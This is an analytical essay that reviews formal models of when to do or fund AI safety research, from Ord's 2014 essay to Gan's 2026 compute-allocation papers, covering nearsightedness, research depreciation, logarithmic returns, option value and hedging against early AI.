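# What formal models of when to do AI safety research have clarified

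## The question, the models and how to test their main defence

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Anyone who wants to contribute has to decide when. A researcher can start on technical problems now, or can first take a degree, recruit colleagues or build an organisation, and then work on those problems with more skills, help or resources. A funder can make grants now, or invest the money and make larger grants in ten years. Since 2014 a few authors have tried to work out which choice does more good, at first in prose and then with equations.

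Most people who have to decide when to fund or do AI safety research do so without formal models. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder's head of AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. The post gives two main reasons for moving quickly. AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years. For researchers, Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises advice from Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd sketches three timelines for AI to outperform people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades, and the sensible career plan depends on which one a person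 expects.

### Returns, and what a timing model computes

*Object-level* safety work is research or policy work aimed directly at reducing a risk, such as developing a technique for detecting deception in an AI system. Training, recruiting, fundraising and deciding what the field should work on reduce risk only through object-level work that somebody does later.

The decision depends on *marginal value*, the extra benefit from one more unit of work or money. Even if safety research as a whole is worth a great deal, that doesn't settle whether one more researcher should start now or in 2035. Marginal value usually falls as work accumulates, because people tend to do the easy and obvious things first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

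*Logarithmic returns* are a specific version, in which each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this is a reasonable approximation when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. If the world will have done *x* researcher-years in all, one more raises the chance by an amount proportional to 1/*x*, so an extra year is worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

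That *x* includes all the work anyone will do before the world needs the solution, including future work. So the value of an hour today depends partly on how much other people will do later, which is one reason timing matters.

The logarithm is an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warns in an appendix that the results depend on it quite a bit. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) instead assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, a lot in the middle and little again near the top. It also applies diminishing returns to each year's budget. Cook and Corlouer's best guess is that doubling research spending within one year raises that year's progress by about 23 percent. Diminishing returns to each year's budget give a funder a reason to spread spending over many years, whereas diminishing returns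 to the total ever spent would not be a reason on their own.

A *timing model* is a set of equations that gives the value of safety work, or of spending on it, as a function of when it happens. The user supplies beliefs about how likely AI is to arrive in each year, how hard the safety problem is, how quickly returns diminish, how fast money or the field will grow, and how much of today's work will still be relevant when AI arrives. The output is either a ratio (how many hours spent one way are worth an hour spent another way) or a schedule (what share of the money to spend each year).

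The spending models all work in roughly the same way. Money earns interest until the funder spends it, and spending adds to a stock of research. The size of that stock on the day AI arrives determines the chance that things go well. A computer then searches for the spending plan that gives the highest chance, averaged over all the possible arrival dates.

### The publications, 2014 to 2026

The sequence starts with a 2014 essay that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote for the Global Priorities Project. The essay has no equations. Ord gave one reason to wait and four to act early, and ended by suggesting that there might be "some big gains by using quantitative models".

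Cotton-Barratt's report came a year later from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the same university. It contains two small models, each comparing a unit of work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years (AI-soon) with a unit aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years (AI-later).

Michael Dickens's 2021 model shifted the focus from labour to money. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research, and the user sets six inputs. Cook and Corlouer's model of October 2022 is much larger, with about 40 free parameters. It splits spending between research and influence over AI developers, and readers can enter their own beliefs in an accompanying notebook. Both models resemble earlier work in the economics of philanthropy on how fast a patient donor should give money away.

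The newest models treat computing power as the scarce resource. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the paper's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, whereas Ord considered decades of careers. Gan asks when in that period safety research should happen, and whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks who should give up computing power for safety work, and when.

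### The defence

These models' numerical results are weak, and their authors say so. Cotton-Barratt calls the models crude and would hesitate to take their output at face value. Five colleagues at the institute gave values from 1.4 to 30 for one of the inputs. Cook supplied the default inputs for the 2022 model and reports thinking about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. Gan's risk figures are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

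The main defence of timing models is that writing the equations brings out distinctions that informal argument had blurred. This defence does not depend on the numbers used. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point, saying that the report's main contribution is the "functional form", meaning the way the quantities combine.

Epstein (2008) makes the general case for this sort of modelling in *Why Model?*. He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, but an implicit one, with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested for consistency. People can choose only whether to write the model down. Once they do, others can change an assumption and see what follows, or try a wide range of inputs to find the ones that matter. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including revealing trade-offs, locating the core uncertainties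 and disciplining policy debate.

Coefficient Giving's claim about money today and money in two years illustrates Epstein's point. The claim is true only if the gain from letting organisations grow early exceeds both the return on two years of investment and the benefit of knowing more about the problem by then. The post doesn't state these comparisons, and the claim sounds like a single observation about hiring. The comparisons may well support the claim, but a critic has no specific term to dispute, whereas an explicit model would have to include them all.

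The best example of the benefit that I would put in the defence's favour is a disagreement between models.

In growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. Gan's companion paper finds the opposite pattern, with safety work heaviest at the start relative to what customers receive. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions, each of which readers can dispute separately: lost customer services count the same at every date, the danger ends when the period of rapid development ends, and safety learning depends on its share of computing power, not the absolute amount. Under the third assumption, early safety work takes little computing power, because 5 percent of a small stock of chips produces as much safety learning as 5 percent of a large one.

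*Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply to Epstein published within months, objects that prediction has been central to judging explanations for centuries and that modellers have no need to play it down. The objection is strong against anyone who says that a timing model *explains* why early work is worth more, since nobody can rerun the arrival of AI to check. It is weaker against the claim that a model separates two ideas people had confused, which can be true even if the model forecasts nothing. But modellers sometimes go further and give advice that depends on the inputs, which the defence of models as a way to draw distinctions does not cover. One of Cotton-Barratt's four conclusions is a weak suggestion to focus more on AI-soon, and the full title of Cook and Corlouer's piece adds that "we should probably be spending more now".

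### A test, and where it is weak

Even the modest claim needs checking, because a model can restate in symbols what everyone already knew. One way to check is to take each distinction separately and ask how it came to light. There are three possibilities:

- (a) An author stated it in words before any model, and the models added nothing of substance.
- (b) An author stated it in words, and a model then gave it an exact meaning, a size or a condition under which it holds.
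- (c) An author first found it as the result of a calculation.

Distinctions of type (c) would support the defence most strongly. Those of type (b) support it to the extent that the exact version would change someone's decision. If nearly all the distinctions were of type (a), the equations would add little.

An example of (a) is the remark in *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short topic page on the EA Forum, that people are short-sighted about future risks and so can target near-term ones better. A reader can understand and act on this without a model.

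For (b), one example is the distinction between the danger of having a powerful AI system in use and the danger of building a stronger one. Gan credits this distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 work. The model adds units, so that the first danger accumulates per month and the second per step of capability gained. Slower development therefore adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless the extra time produces safety knowledge that reduces both.

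A candidate for (c) comes from the same paper. Suppose a company spends a year on safety research alone and then resumes development. In Gan's scenario computing power quadruples in a year, so the company can reproduce its original development path, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. That leaves the rest for more safety research or for customers. Gan presents this as an equation and builds the paper's main policy on it. But somebody could have noticed without algebra that half of the old amount is an eighth of an amount four times as large, and the paper does not show whether Gan noticed this first and wrote the equation afterwards.

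The test is weak because the order of publication, though easy to establish, does not show what anyone needed in order to have the idea. An author may calculate in private and publish only prose. Ord wrote that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, but gave no derivation, so the figure might be a guess or the result of an unpublished calculation. Cotton-Barratt's report puts the central argument in words on its first page and the equations several pages later, but that order does not show which Cotton-Barratt worked out first. Private calculation has also become easier. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude, under the author's direction, derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code for both papers, and an essayist could now get the same help without mentioning it.

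Dates therefore need to be weighed with other evidence. If careful writers got a point wrong in prose until someone did the calculation, that is strong evidence that the model clarified it. An author's own surprise is weaker evidence. Cook and Corlouer found that a warning period shortly before human-level AI would raise the best rate of spending in the years before the warning, and they called this "perhaps unexpected". But a surprising result can also come from an odd assumption or a failed computation, and they caution that their numerical method does not always find the best schedule.

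## Why early work may aim at the wrong problem

The one reason Ord gives for waiting is *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it, so work on a distant threat is more likely to be misdirected.

In the essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. The essay gives two slightly different lists of how such work can lose its value. Between them they contain four possibilities:

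- She worked on the wrong risk, because some threat other than AI turned out to matter more.
- She worked on the wrong part of the right risk. Another part of the AI problem was the critical one, or regulation would have helped more than technical research.
- Other people, such as mainstream AI researchers, would have done the work anyway.
- Tools that people built later would have made the same work much easier.

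Perfect foresight would have saved her from the first three but not from the lack of tools. This matters for how long to wait, because knowledge of the problem and better tools may not arrive at the same time. The design of the first dangerous AI systems might become clear years before anyone has software that speeds up safety research, or the software might come first.

These losses are the basis for Ord's guess that early research could have less than a tenth of its later value. Four moderate losses could produce a figure that small, since a sixteenth of the expected value would remain if each independently halved it. Money and political influence lose less value because people can redirect them once the problem is clearer.

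### The distance has shrunk

The guess also depends on a forecast. Ord cited a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, in which the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay roughly 25 to 35 years away.

Twelve years later, in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. That date is close to the survey's, but it is now only 12 years away, and transformative AI is a higher bar than roughly human-level AI.

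Some forecasters expect powerful AI sooner than that, and others expect it later. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 percent range still runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

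The case for delaying research weakens as the time until it is needed gets shorter. If research loses value at a steady rate (an assumption Ord did not make) and the loss reaches a factor of ten after 25 to 35 years, research done 12 years ahead would keep between a third and a little under half of its value, and research done four years ahead would keep 70 percent or more.

Even so, ten years is long enough for safety work to end up addressing the wrong problem. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, a different government will hold power in the United States, and the core technology may have changed. There were no large language models nine years before the essay appeared. Ord therefore recommends less enthusiasm for plans that only suit today's world.

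### The relevance factor

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt represented nearsightedness with a *relevance factor*, n(X), the relevance of extra work done now on problem X relative to the same amount done when AI has nearly arrived. If n(X) is 0.5, two hours of work today achieve as much as one hour near AI's arrival.

Cotton-Barratt estimates the ratio n(S)/n(L), where S stands for AI-soon and L for AI-later, because the calculation doesn't require a value of n for either problem alone. Five colleagues, without conferring, gave values of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The median of 1.5 means that an hour of work on AI-soon fits its problem 1.5 times as well as an hour on AI-later.

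One colleague's estimate was below 1, the reverse of what nearsightedness predicts. The report gives no reason. A possible reason is that people preparing for AI-soon have less time and may have to assume a particular kind of AI, as Cotton-Barratt mentions, and that assumption can be wrong.

The ratio of n(S) to n(L) cannot confirm or refute Ord's guess of a tenth. If n(L) is 0.1, a ratio of 1.5 puts n(S) at 0.15, so most of today's work on AI-soon would also be aimed at the wrong problem. If n(L) is 0.6, the same ratio puts n(S) at 0.9, and today's work on either problem is reasonably well aimed. In prose, both n(L) and the ratio are called nearsightedness, but someone deciding whether to postpone work on AI-later needs n(L), while someone choosing between the two problems needs only the ratio.

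The formula also implies, though Cotton-Barratt does not spell this out, that lower relevance does not reduce the value of extra work if it affects everyone's work equally. The formula weights all work by relevance, including work that other people have yet to do. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra hour depends on the proportion by which it increases that weighted total. Suppose AI-soon will receive 100 researcher-years, all with a relevance of 0.5. An extra year adds 0.5 to a total of 50, an increase of 1 percent. If all the work were fully relevant, an extra year would add 1 to a total of 100, which is also an increase of 1 percent.

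Poor aim makes an early hour less valuable only when better-aimed hours will follow. Suppose AI-later will receive 100 researcher-years now, with a relevance of 0.1, and 900 later, with a relevance of 1. The weighted total is 910. An extra year adds about 0.01 percent now or about 0.11 percent later, which is Ord's factor of ten. So the penalty for poor aim is largest for problems on which people will do most of the work later. This result assumes logarithmic returns. Without them, relevance would not cancel exactly when all hours are equally well aimed, and it might not cancel at all.

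### Research that loses value each year

Cook and Corlouer represent the same worry as *depreciation*. Their stock of research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models. Each year it loses a fixed proportion of its value, because approaches to AI change and because people forget or lose results. If nobody adds to a stock R(0), the amount left after *t* years is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(λt),

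where λ is a negative number. A λ of −0.03 means a loss of about 3 percent a year.

To choose λ, they ask what fraction of research on current language models would still be useful if human-level AI did not arrive until 2050. Their guess is 1 to 30 percent. Taking the logarithm of each fraction and dividing by the number of years, which they give as 38, yields

- ln(0.01)/38 = −0.12
- ln(0.30)/38 = −0.03

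The article mistakenly prints −0.12 for both rates. The first rate halves the value of research in about 6 years, and the second takes about 22. The article also uses the wrong number of years, because 2050 was 28 years away when it was written. With 28 years, the rates are −0.16 and −0.04.

Their default for λ is −0.03, which gives a half-life of about 23 years. At that rate, 43 percent of today's research would still be useful after 28 years, more than their most hopeful guess for language-model research. The default may still be reasonable, because skilled researchers can adapt to a new kind of AI more easily than finished results can be applied to it. But their 90 percent interval for λ runs from −0.2 to −0.01, or half-lives of 3.5 to 69 years.

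Guesses that look unrelated in their original form can be compared as yearly rates. The table converts Cotton-Barratt's ratios to yearly rates by assuming steady decay and using the midpoint of each period, which is 10 years away for AI-soon and 45 years away for AI-later.

| Guess | Implied loss per year | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: less than a tenth of the value, 25 to 35 years ahead | at least 7 to 9 percent | at most 8 to 11 years |
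| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues: median ratio of 1.5 | about 1 percent | about 60 years |
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues: highest ratio, 3 | about 3 percent | about 22 years |
| Cook and Corlouer: default | 3 percent | 23 years |
| Cook and Corlouer: language-model research, over 28 years | 4 to 16 percent | 4 to 16 years |

The guesses differ partly because people were guessing different things. Ord's tenth includes work that others would have done anyway. Cotton-Barratt's n(L) describes work that somebody has aimed at AI-later as well as they can, which should stay useful longer than language-model research that nobody chose with 2050 in mind.

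The two models also make opposite assumptions about whether work carries over. Cotton-Barratt treats AI-soon and AI-later as separate problems, so an hour on one contributes nothing to the other. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single stock of research, which depreciates over time, serves every possible arrival date. Real research presumably falls in between. A method for testing whether an AI system is deceptive might work on several kinds of AI, while a fix for one company's training process might not work on the next model. Steady depreciation also describes such cases poorly. Research on language models could keep nearly all its value as long as companies build language models, then lose most of it within a year or two if they switch to something else.

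Better estimates of nearsightedness may be possible. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a $119,670 grant with Cotton-Barratt as primary investigator, describes a plan to estimate it from historical predictions by looking at how people once proposed to deal with challenges that were still to come. Researchers would presumably then check how many of those proposals proved useful. Cook and Corlouer cite no estimate of this kind.

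### One fact, two recommendations

Ord treats nearsightedness as a reason to postpone object-level work, while Cotton-Barratt lists the same nearsightedness as one of two major reasons to work now on scenarios where AI arrives soon. The Future of Life Institute summary agrees with Cotton-Barratt, counting it among the forces that push people towards near-term problems.

Suppose an hour of work has a relevance of 0.5 if done 10 years before AI arrives and 0.1 if done 40 years before. Ord considers when to work on a given scenario, so a researcher preparing for AI arriving in 40 years should wait, because in 30 years each hour will be five times as relevant. Cotton-Barratt considers which scenario to work on now. A researcher deciding how to use this year should focus on AI arriving in 10 years, because an hour now is five times as relevant to that scenario as to AI arriving in 40.

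In 2014 Ord reasoned mainly as if AI were 25 to 35 years away. That assumption leaves no near scenario to prepare for, so it supports only waiting. If AI could arrive at a wide range of dates, a person free to choose would prepare for early AI now and leave most of the detailed work on late AI until it is closer. Talking to Wiblin, Ord accepts that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected. But he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and prefers that different people specialise in different horizons.

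In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the recommendation depends on how far away human-level AI is. A funder can convert lasting assets, such as skills and trust, into short-lived work, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. The short-lived work loses almost 40 percent of its value each year. If the median date for human-level AI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first convert up to about 3 percent of the assets a year. If the median date is 2030, the funder should at first convert 5 to 10 percent a year, even though the work depreciates at the same rate.

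Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, separates the probability of each arrival date from the impact that a given strategy would have if AI arrived then, which it calls leverage. Nearsightedness affects leverage, not how likely early AI is. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI-later much more likely, which was a reason to prioritise AI-soon less, however well people could aim their work at it. That reason is much weaker for anyone who accepts forecasts such as Kokotajlo's.

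### The economics of waiting for information

Economists formalised a related question forty years before Ord's essay, which does not mention their work. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher consider an irreversible decision, such as whether to develop a wilderness, when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. If the decision-maker will learn more later, preserving the wilderness for now has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

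For example, developing a valley might be worth 20 today, or 16 if the planner waits ten years. Leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 30 or 0, with equal chances, so 15 on average. A planner who expects to learn nothing should develop now, because 20 is more than 16 or 15. But waiting is better if the planner will know in ten years what the wild valley is worth, because preserving it if it is worth 30 and otherwise developing it for 16 gives an average of 23.

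The quasi-option value here is 7, the difference between waiting with learning (23) and waiting without it (16). Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) compares this concept with the Dixit-Pindyck option value from investment theory, which measures the gain from waiting over the best choice available today. In the valley, that gain would be 3. Ord's factor of ten is more like the 7, because it counts the benefit of better aim but leaves out what is lost by delaying. Ord acknowledges this, saying that later work is worth more *other things being equal*.

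The short post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that waiting is worthwhile only if later decisions will be better informed or the action itself will become more valuable. These conditions correspond to the two parts of Ord's argument, since information corrects bad aim and new tools make the work more productive. The post adds that delay can also mean missing a key window. Waiting keeps both choices open in the valley, but in AI safety it can close one of them because AI may arrive first.

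Waiting also does not always bring the needed information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Companies will resolve some ignorance about AI by building more capable systems, whatever safety researchers do. But some information comes only from specialist research, which nobody will do if everyone waits. Ord allows that people may need to do some of this research early to find out whether a risk is credible or which part of it to focus on.

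Information can also come too late to use. Cook and Corlouer expect research spending to achieve much less in the last months before human-level AI arrives, because people may panic and only a few researchers inside AI companies may have the access they need. They expect this even though it will be clearer by then what human-level AI will look like, which they list as a reason spending might achieve more. In their best guess, doubling research spending in those months adds less than 4 percent to the progress made, compared with 23 percent in ordinary years.

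Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis covers learning more completely than the timing models do. Their planner expects new information and will choose differently depending on what it is. The relevance factor and the depreciation rate only reduce the value of work for being early, and don't account for new information. Cook and Corlouer's funder sets a spending schedule at the start and departs from it only if warned that AI is close.

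Under the test, nearsightedness only just belongs in category (b). Ord described it in words, and the models defined it and estimated its size. That estimate is too uncertain to settle many decisions. Across Cook and Corlouer's 90 percent interval, research from 2026 would keep anywhere from 6 to 87 percent of its value by 2040. The point that the same fact supports both waiting and working on AI-soon belongs in (a), since Cotton-Barratt explains the second use in a paragraph of plain prose before giving any equations. The best candidate for (c) is the result that a shared handicap cancels out under logarithmic returns. This is hard to see without the formula, but Cotton-Barratt wrote down the formula and did not draw that conclusion from it.

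## How an uncertain deadline raises the value of early work

In 2014 Ord recommended spending more of the following decade on choosing a direction, building skills and enlarging the field. A year later Cotton-Barratt pointed out that AI might arrive before the decade was over. An extra hour of safety work now will make more difference if AI arrives early, because few people will have worked on safety by then and only people working now can contribute. If AI arrives late, a larger and richer field will have had decades to prepare, and an hour of today's work will be a small part of the total.

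### When to work, and which arrival date to work for

The argument affects both when to work on a given problem and which arrival date to prepare for. Nearsightedness and an uncertain deadline both favour preparing for early AI, but nearsightedness favours waiting to start work, while an uncertain deadline favours starting early.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 40, and the world will have done 100 researcher-years of safety work by the earlier date or 1,000 by the later one. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. An extra year of work done now helps in either case, so its expected value is 0.5/100 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.0055. The same work done 20 years from now helps only if AI arrives late, so its expected value is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. Waiting therefore loses 91 percent of the value, even though the chance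 of missing the deadline is only 50 percent, because little other work will have been done if AI arrives early.

The example leaves out nearsightedness. Waiting would be the better choice only if work done now were less than an eleventh as relevant as work done in 20 years. Ord guessed that early research could have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, so with these invented numbers, nearsightedness roughly cancels the advantage of working early.

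Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason not to wait that does not depend on diminishing returns. Humanity may not survive long enough to face the later risks, or unforeseen events may ruin long preparations.

The equations in the 2015 report cover only the choice of arrival date, however, so their result is not advice on when to work.

### The first model, step by step

Let S stand for AI-soon (within 20 years) and L for AI-later (20 to 70 years away). The value v of a little extra work on problem X is the probability p that the world will face X, times the increase m in the chance of solving it:

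v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

To find m, Cotton-Barratt relies on an earlier post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, in which a problem has a threshold D. Spending D units of resources solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, so the chance that r units are enough is the probability that D is no larger than r. If D is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, returns are logarithmic, and once r units have been spent, the value of one more is proportional to 1/r.

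Work done now may fit the problem poorly, so the relevance factor n(X) scales it down:

m(X) ∝ n(X) / r(X)

Here r(X) is all the work that X will ever receive before the world needs the solution, also weighted by relevance. Dividing v(S) by v(L) gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The r terms are upside down compared with the other two because more total work makes an extra hour less valuable.

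The definition of r differs from a common measure of neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a framework for comparing problems that treats neglectedness as inversely proportional to the resources already spent. We can learn little from past work about the difference between AI-soon and AI-later, which comes mainly from the years of work still to come.

The appendix to the 2015 report adds a term for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt leaves it out of the main model because its effect is small. If difficulty could span six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the term would change the ratio by a factor of only 2.

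### What the estimates give

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. Eight of them estimated p(S)/p(L) after a discussion. Their median was 0.22, which means an 18 percent chance of AI-soon if AI arrives within 70 years. The researchers also gave five estimates for each of the other two ratios, without discussion. The median for n(S)/n(L) was 1.5. The estimates of r(L)/r(S) were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30, with a median of 10.

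The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Although AI-soon is less than a quarter as likely as AI-later, an extra hour on it is worth about three times as much, if the hour has no effect on how much work others do. (Cotton-Barratt's second model drops that condition and reverses the result.)

Total work could be ten times as large for AI-later without growing rapidly. If AI arrived at the midpoint of each period, 10 or 45 years away, a constant amount of work each year would give a ratio of 4.5. Growth of 4 percent a year would raise the ratio to 10, and growth of 10 percent a year would raise it to about 45, above the highest of the five estimates.

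The result of 3.3 applies to the next hour of work. If people moved more work to AI-soon, r(S) would rise and the advantage would shrink. Under the median estimates, AI-soon will receive a tenth as much work as AI-later. An extra hour would be worth the same on both if AI-soon received a third as much, so its total would have to more than triple before the advantage disappeared.

The table shows what happens when one input moves to its lowest or highest estimate and the other two stay at their medians.

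| Input | Result with lowest estimate | Result with highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), from 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 | 26 |
| n(S)/n(L), from 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| r(L)/r(S), from 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

Only the lowest estimate of r(L)/r(S) is enough on its own to favour AI-later. If all three inputs vary together, the result ranges from about 0.12 to about 153. This range exaggerates the disagreement, since no colleague necessarily held all three extreme views. With p(S)/p(L) at its median, pairing each estimate of n(S)/n(L) with each estimate of r(L)/r(S) gives 25 results, 19 of which favour AI-soon. But the report lists each set of estimates from lowest to highest, so readers cannot work out what any one colleague's views implied. Cotton-Barratt says switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

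The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Setting p(S)/p(L) to 1 and leaving the other factors unchanged gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15. A ratio of 1 is not far from Ord's current forecast, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and so puts somewhat less than half of the probability before 2035, when the AI-soon period ends. The 15 is only an illustration, because far more people now work on preparing for early AI than in 2015, so the median of 10 for r(L)/r(S) is probably out of date too.

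### If returns diminish at a different rate

Cotton-Barratt does not calculate how much the result depends on logarithmic returns. Suppose that the value of an extra hour falls as 1/r^k. Logarithmic returns are the case k = 1. A higher k means that returns diminish faster, and k = 0 means that they do not diminish at all. With the median estimates the ratio becomes

v(S)/v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^k = 0.33 × 10^k

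At k = 2, an hour on AI-soon is worth 33 times as much as an hour on AI-later. At k = 0.5 they are worth almost the same, and at k = 0 the hour on AI-soon is worth a third as much. The hour on AI-later is worth more when k is below about 0.48.

If k = 1, a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten. At k = 0.48, each factor of ten is 3.3 times as likely as the one below it. For a problem that needs between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, this means a probability of about 2 percent for the easiest range (10 to 100) and about 70 percent for the hardest (10,000 to 100,000). Anyone more pessimistic than that should prefer to work on AI-later, because the small amount of work that AI-soon will receive is very unlikely to be enough, with or without an extra hour.

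Delaney's *What timelines to act on* makes a similar point without equations. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might focus on scenarios where AI arrives late, because the worlds with a good chance of survival are mostly those with more time, while someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, because most of the remaining danger is there. Cotton-Barratt's model can represent this disagreement only if k can vary, but the 2015 report fixes k at 1.

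### Averaging one over the total

Nobody knows how much work, r, a problem will receive, so a user of the model has to average over the possibilities. Cotton-Barratt points out that the right quantity to average is 1/r, because it determines the value of an extra hour. Averaging 1/r instead of r can change the answer as much as the choice of k does.

Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 or 100. The average of r is 50.5, and 1/50.5 is about 0.02. The average of 1/r is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, about 25 times as large. Averaging r first understates the value of an extra hour, because nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that hardly anyone else works on the problem.

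The effect on the 2015 result depends on which total is uncertain. The figures here treat the five estimates of r(L)/r(S) as equally likely. If r(S) is known and r(L) is uncertain, the effective ratio falls from 10 to about 4.6, and the advantage of AI-soon falls from 3.3 to 1.5. This happens because interest in AI safety might fade, which would leave work on AI-later more neglected than expected. If r(L) is known and r(S) is uncertain, the effective ratio rises to 13.3 and the advantage to 4.4. The report does not say which case its contributors had in mind, or whether they were thinking of an average at all.

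### Hedging against early AI

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord accepts the case for preparing for early AI, but is less keen on it than the figure of 3.3 would suggest. He recommends hedging, or giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting that AI will come early. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected the opposite bias, because people dislike spending twenty years preparing for an unlikely event and then looking foolish when it doesn't happen.

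A small extension of Cotton-Barratt's model gives an amount for "somewhat more". Suppose AI arrives early with probability *p*. People will do *W* researcher-years of safety work before the early date. If AI has not arrived by then, people will do *F* more, all of it on late AI. If all work is equally relevant and returns are logarithmic, the best amount of the first *W* to aim at early AI is

*p* × (*W* + *F*), or all of *W* if that is smaller.

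Suppose early AI has a 20 percent chance and *W* = 100. If nobody will do any work after the early date, 20 researcher-years should go to early AI, in proportion to its probability. If people will do another 100 afterwards, the figure is 40. If they will do another 900, the formula gives 200, which is more than the 100 available, so all 100 should go to early AI. Focusing on early AI could therefore be a sensible hedge even if it looks like a bet, because today's researchers cover the early dates and later researchers can cover the rest.

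This holds only if the work on late AI can wait, and Ord's main argument is that some of it can't. Founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a government department takes years and can't be rushed at the end. In his example, a book takes about five years to go from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time.

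Adjusting only for the book's 80 percent chance of being finished before AI arrives can mislead. Suppose the alternative is direct research that is worth 1 if AI arrives after five years. If the research is also worth 1 when AI arrives sooner, the book has to be worth more than 1.25 to be the better choice. If the research is worth 10 when AI arrives sooner, because so few other people will have contributed, its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the book has to be worth more than 3.5. Ord also says that the present neglect of AI safety multiplies the value of direct work now, sometimes by more than the risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a long project. He still guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time, since the best option is often several times better than the next.

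In Cotton-Barratt's model, today's neglect of safety makes an hour of work today more valuable only because AI might arrive before others catch up. If AI arrives in 2060, the total work done by then matters, not how few people were working in 2026. Ord's wording, that safety is more neglected now than it will be later, is less exact than the model's formula on this point.

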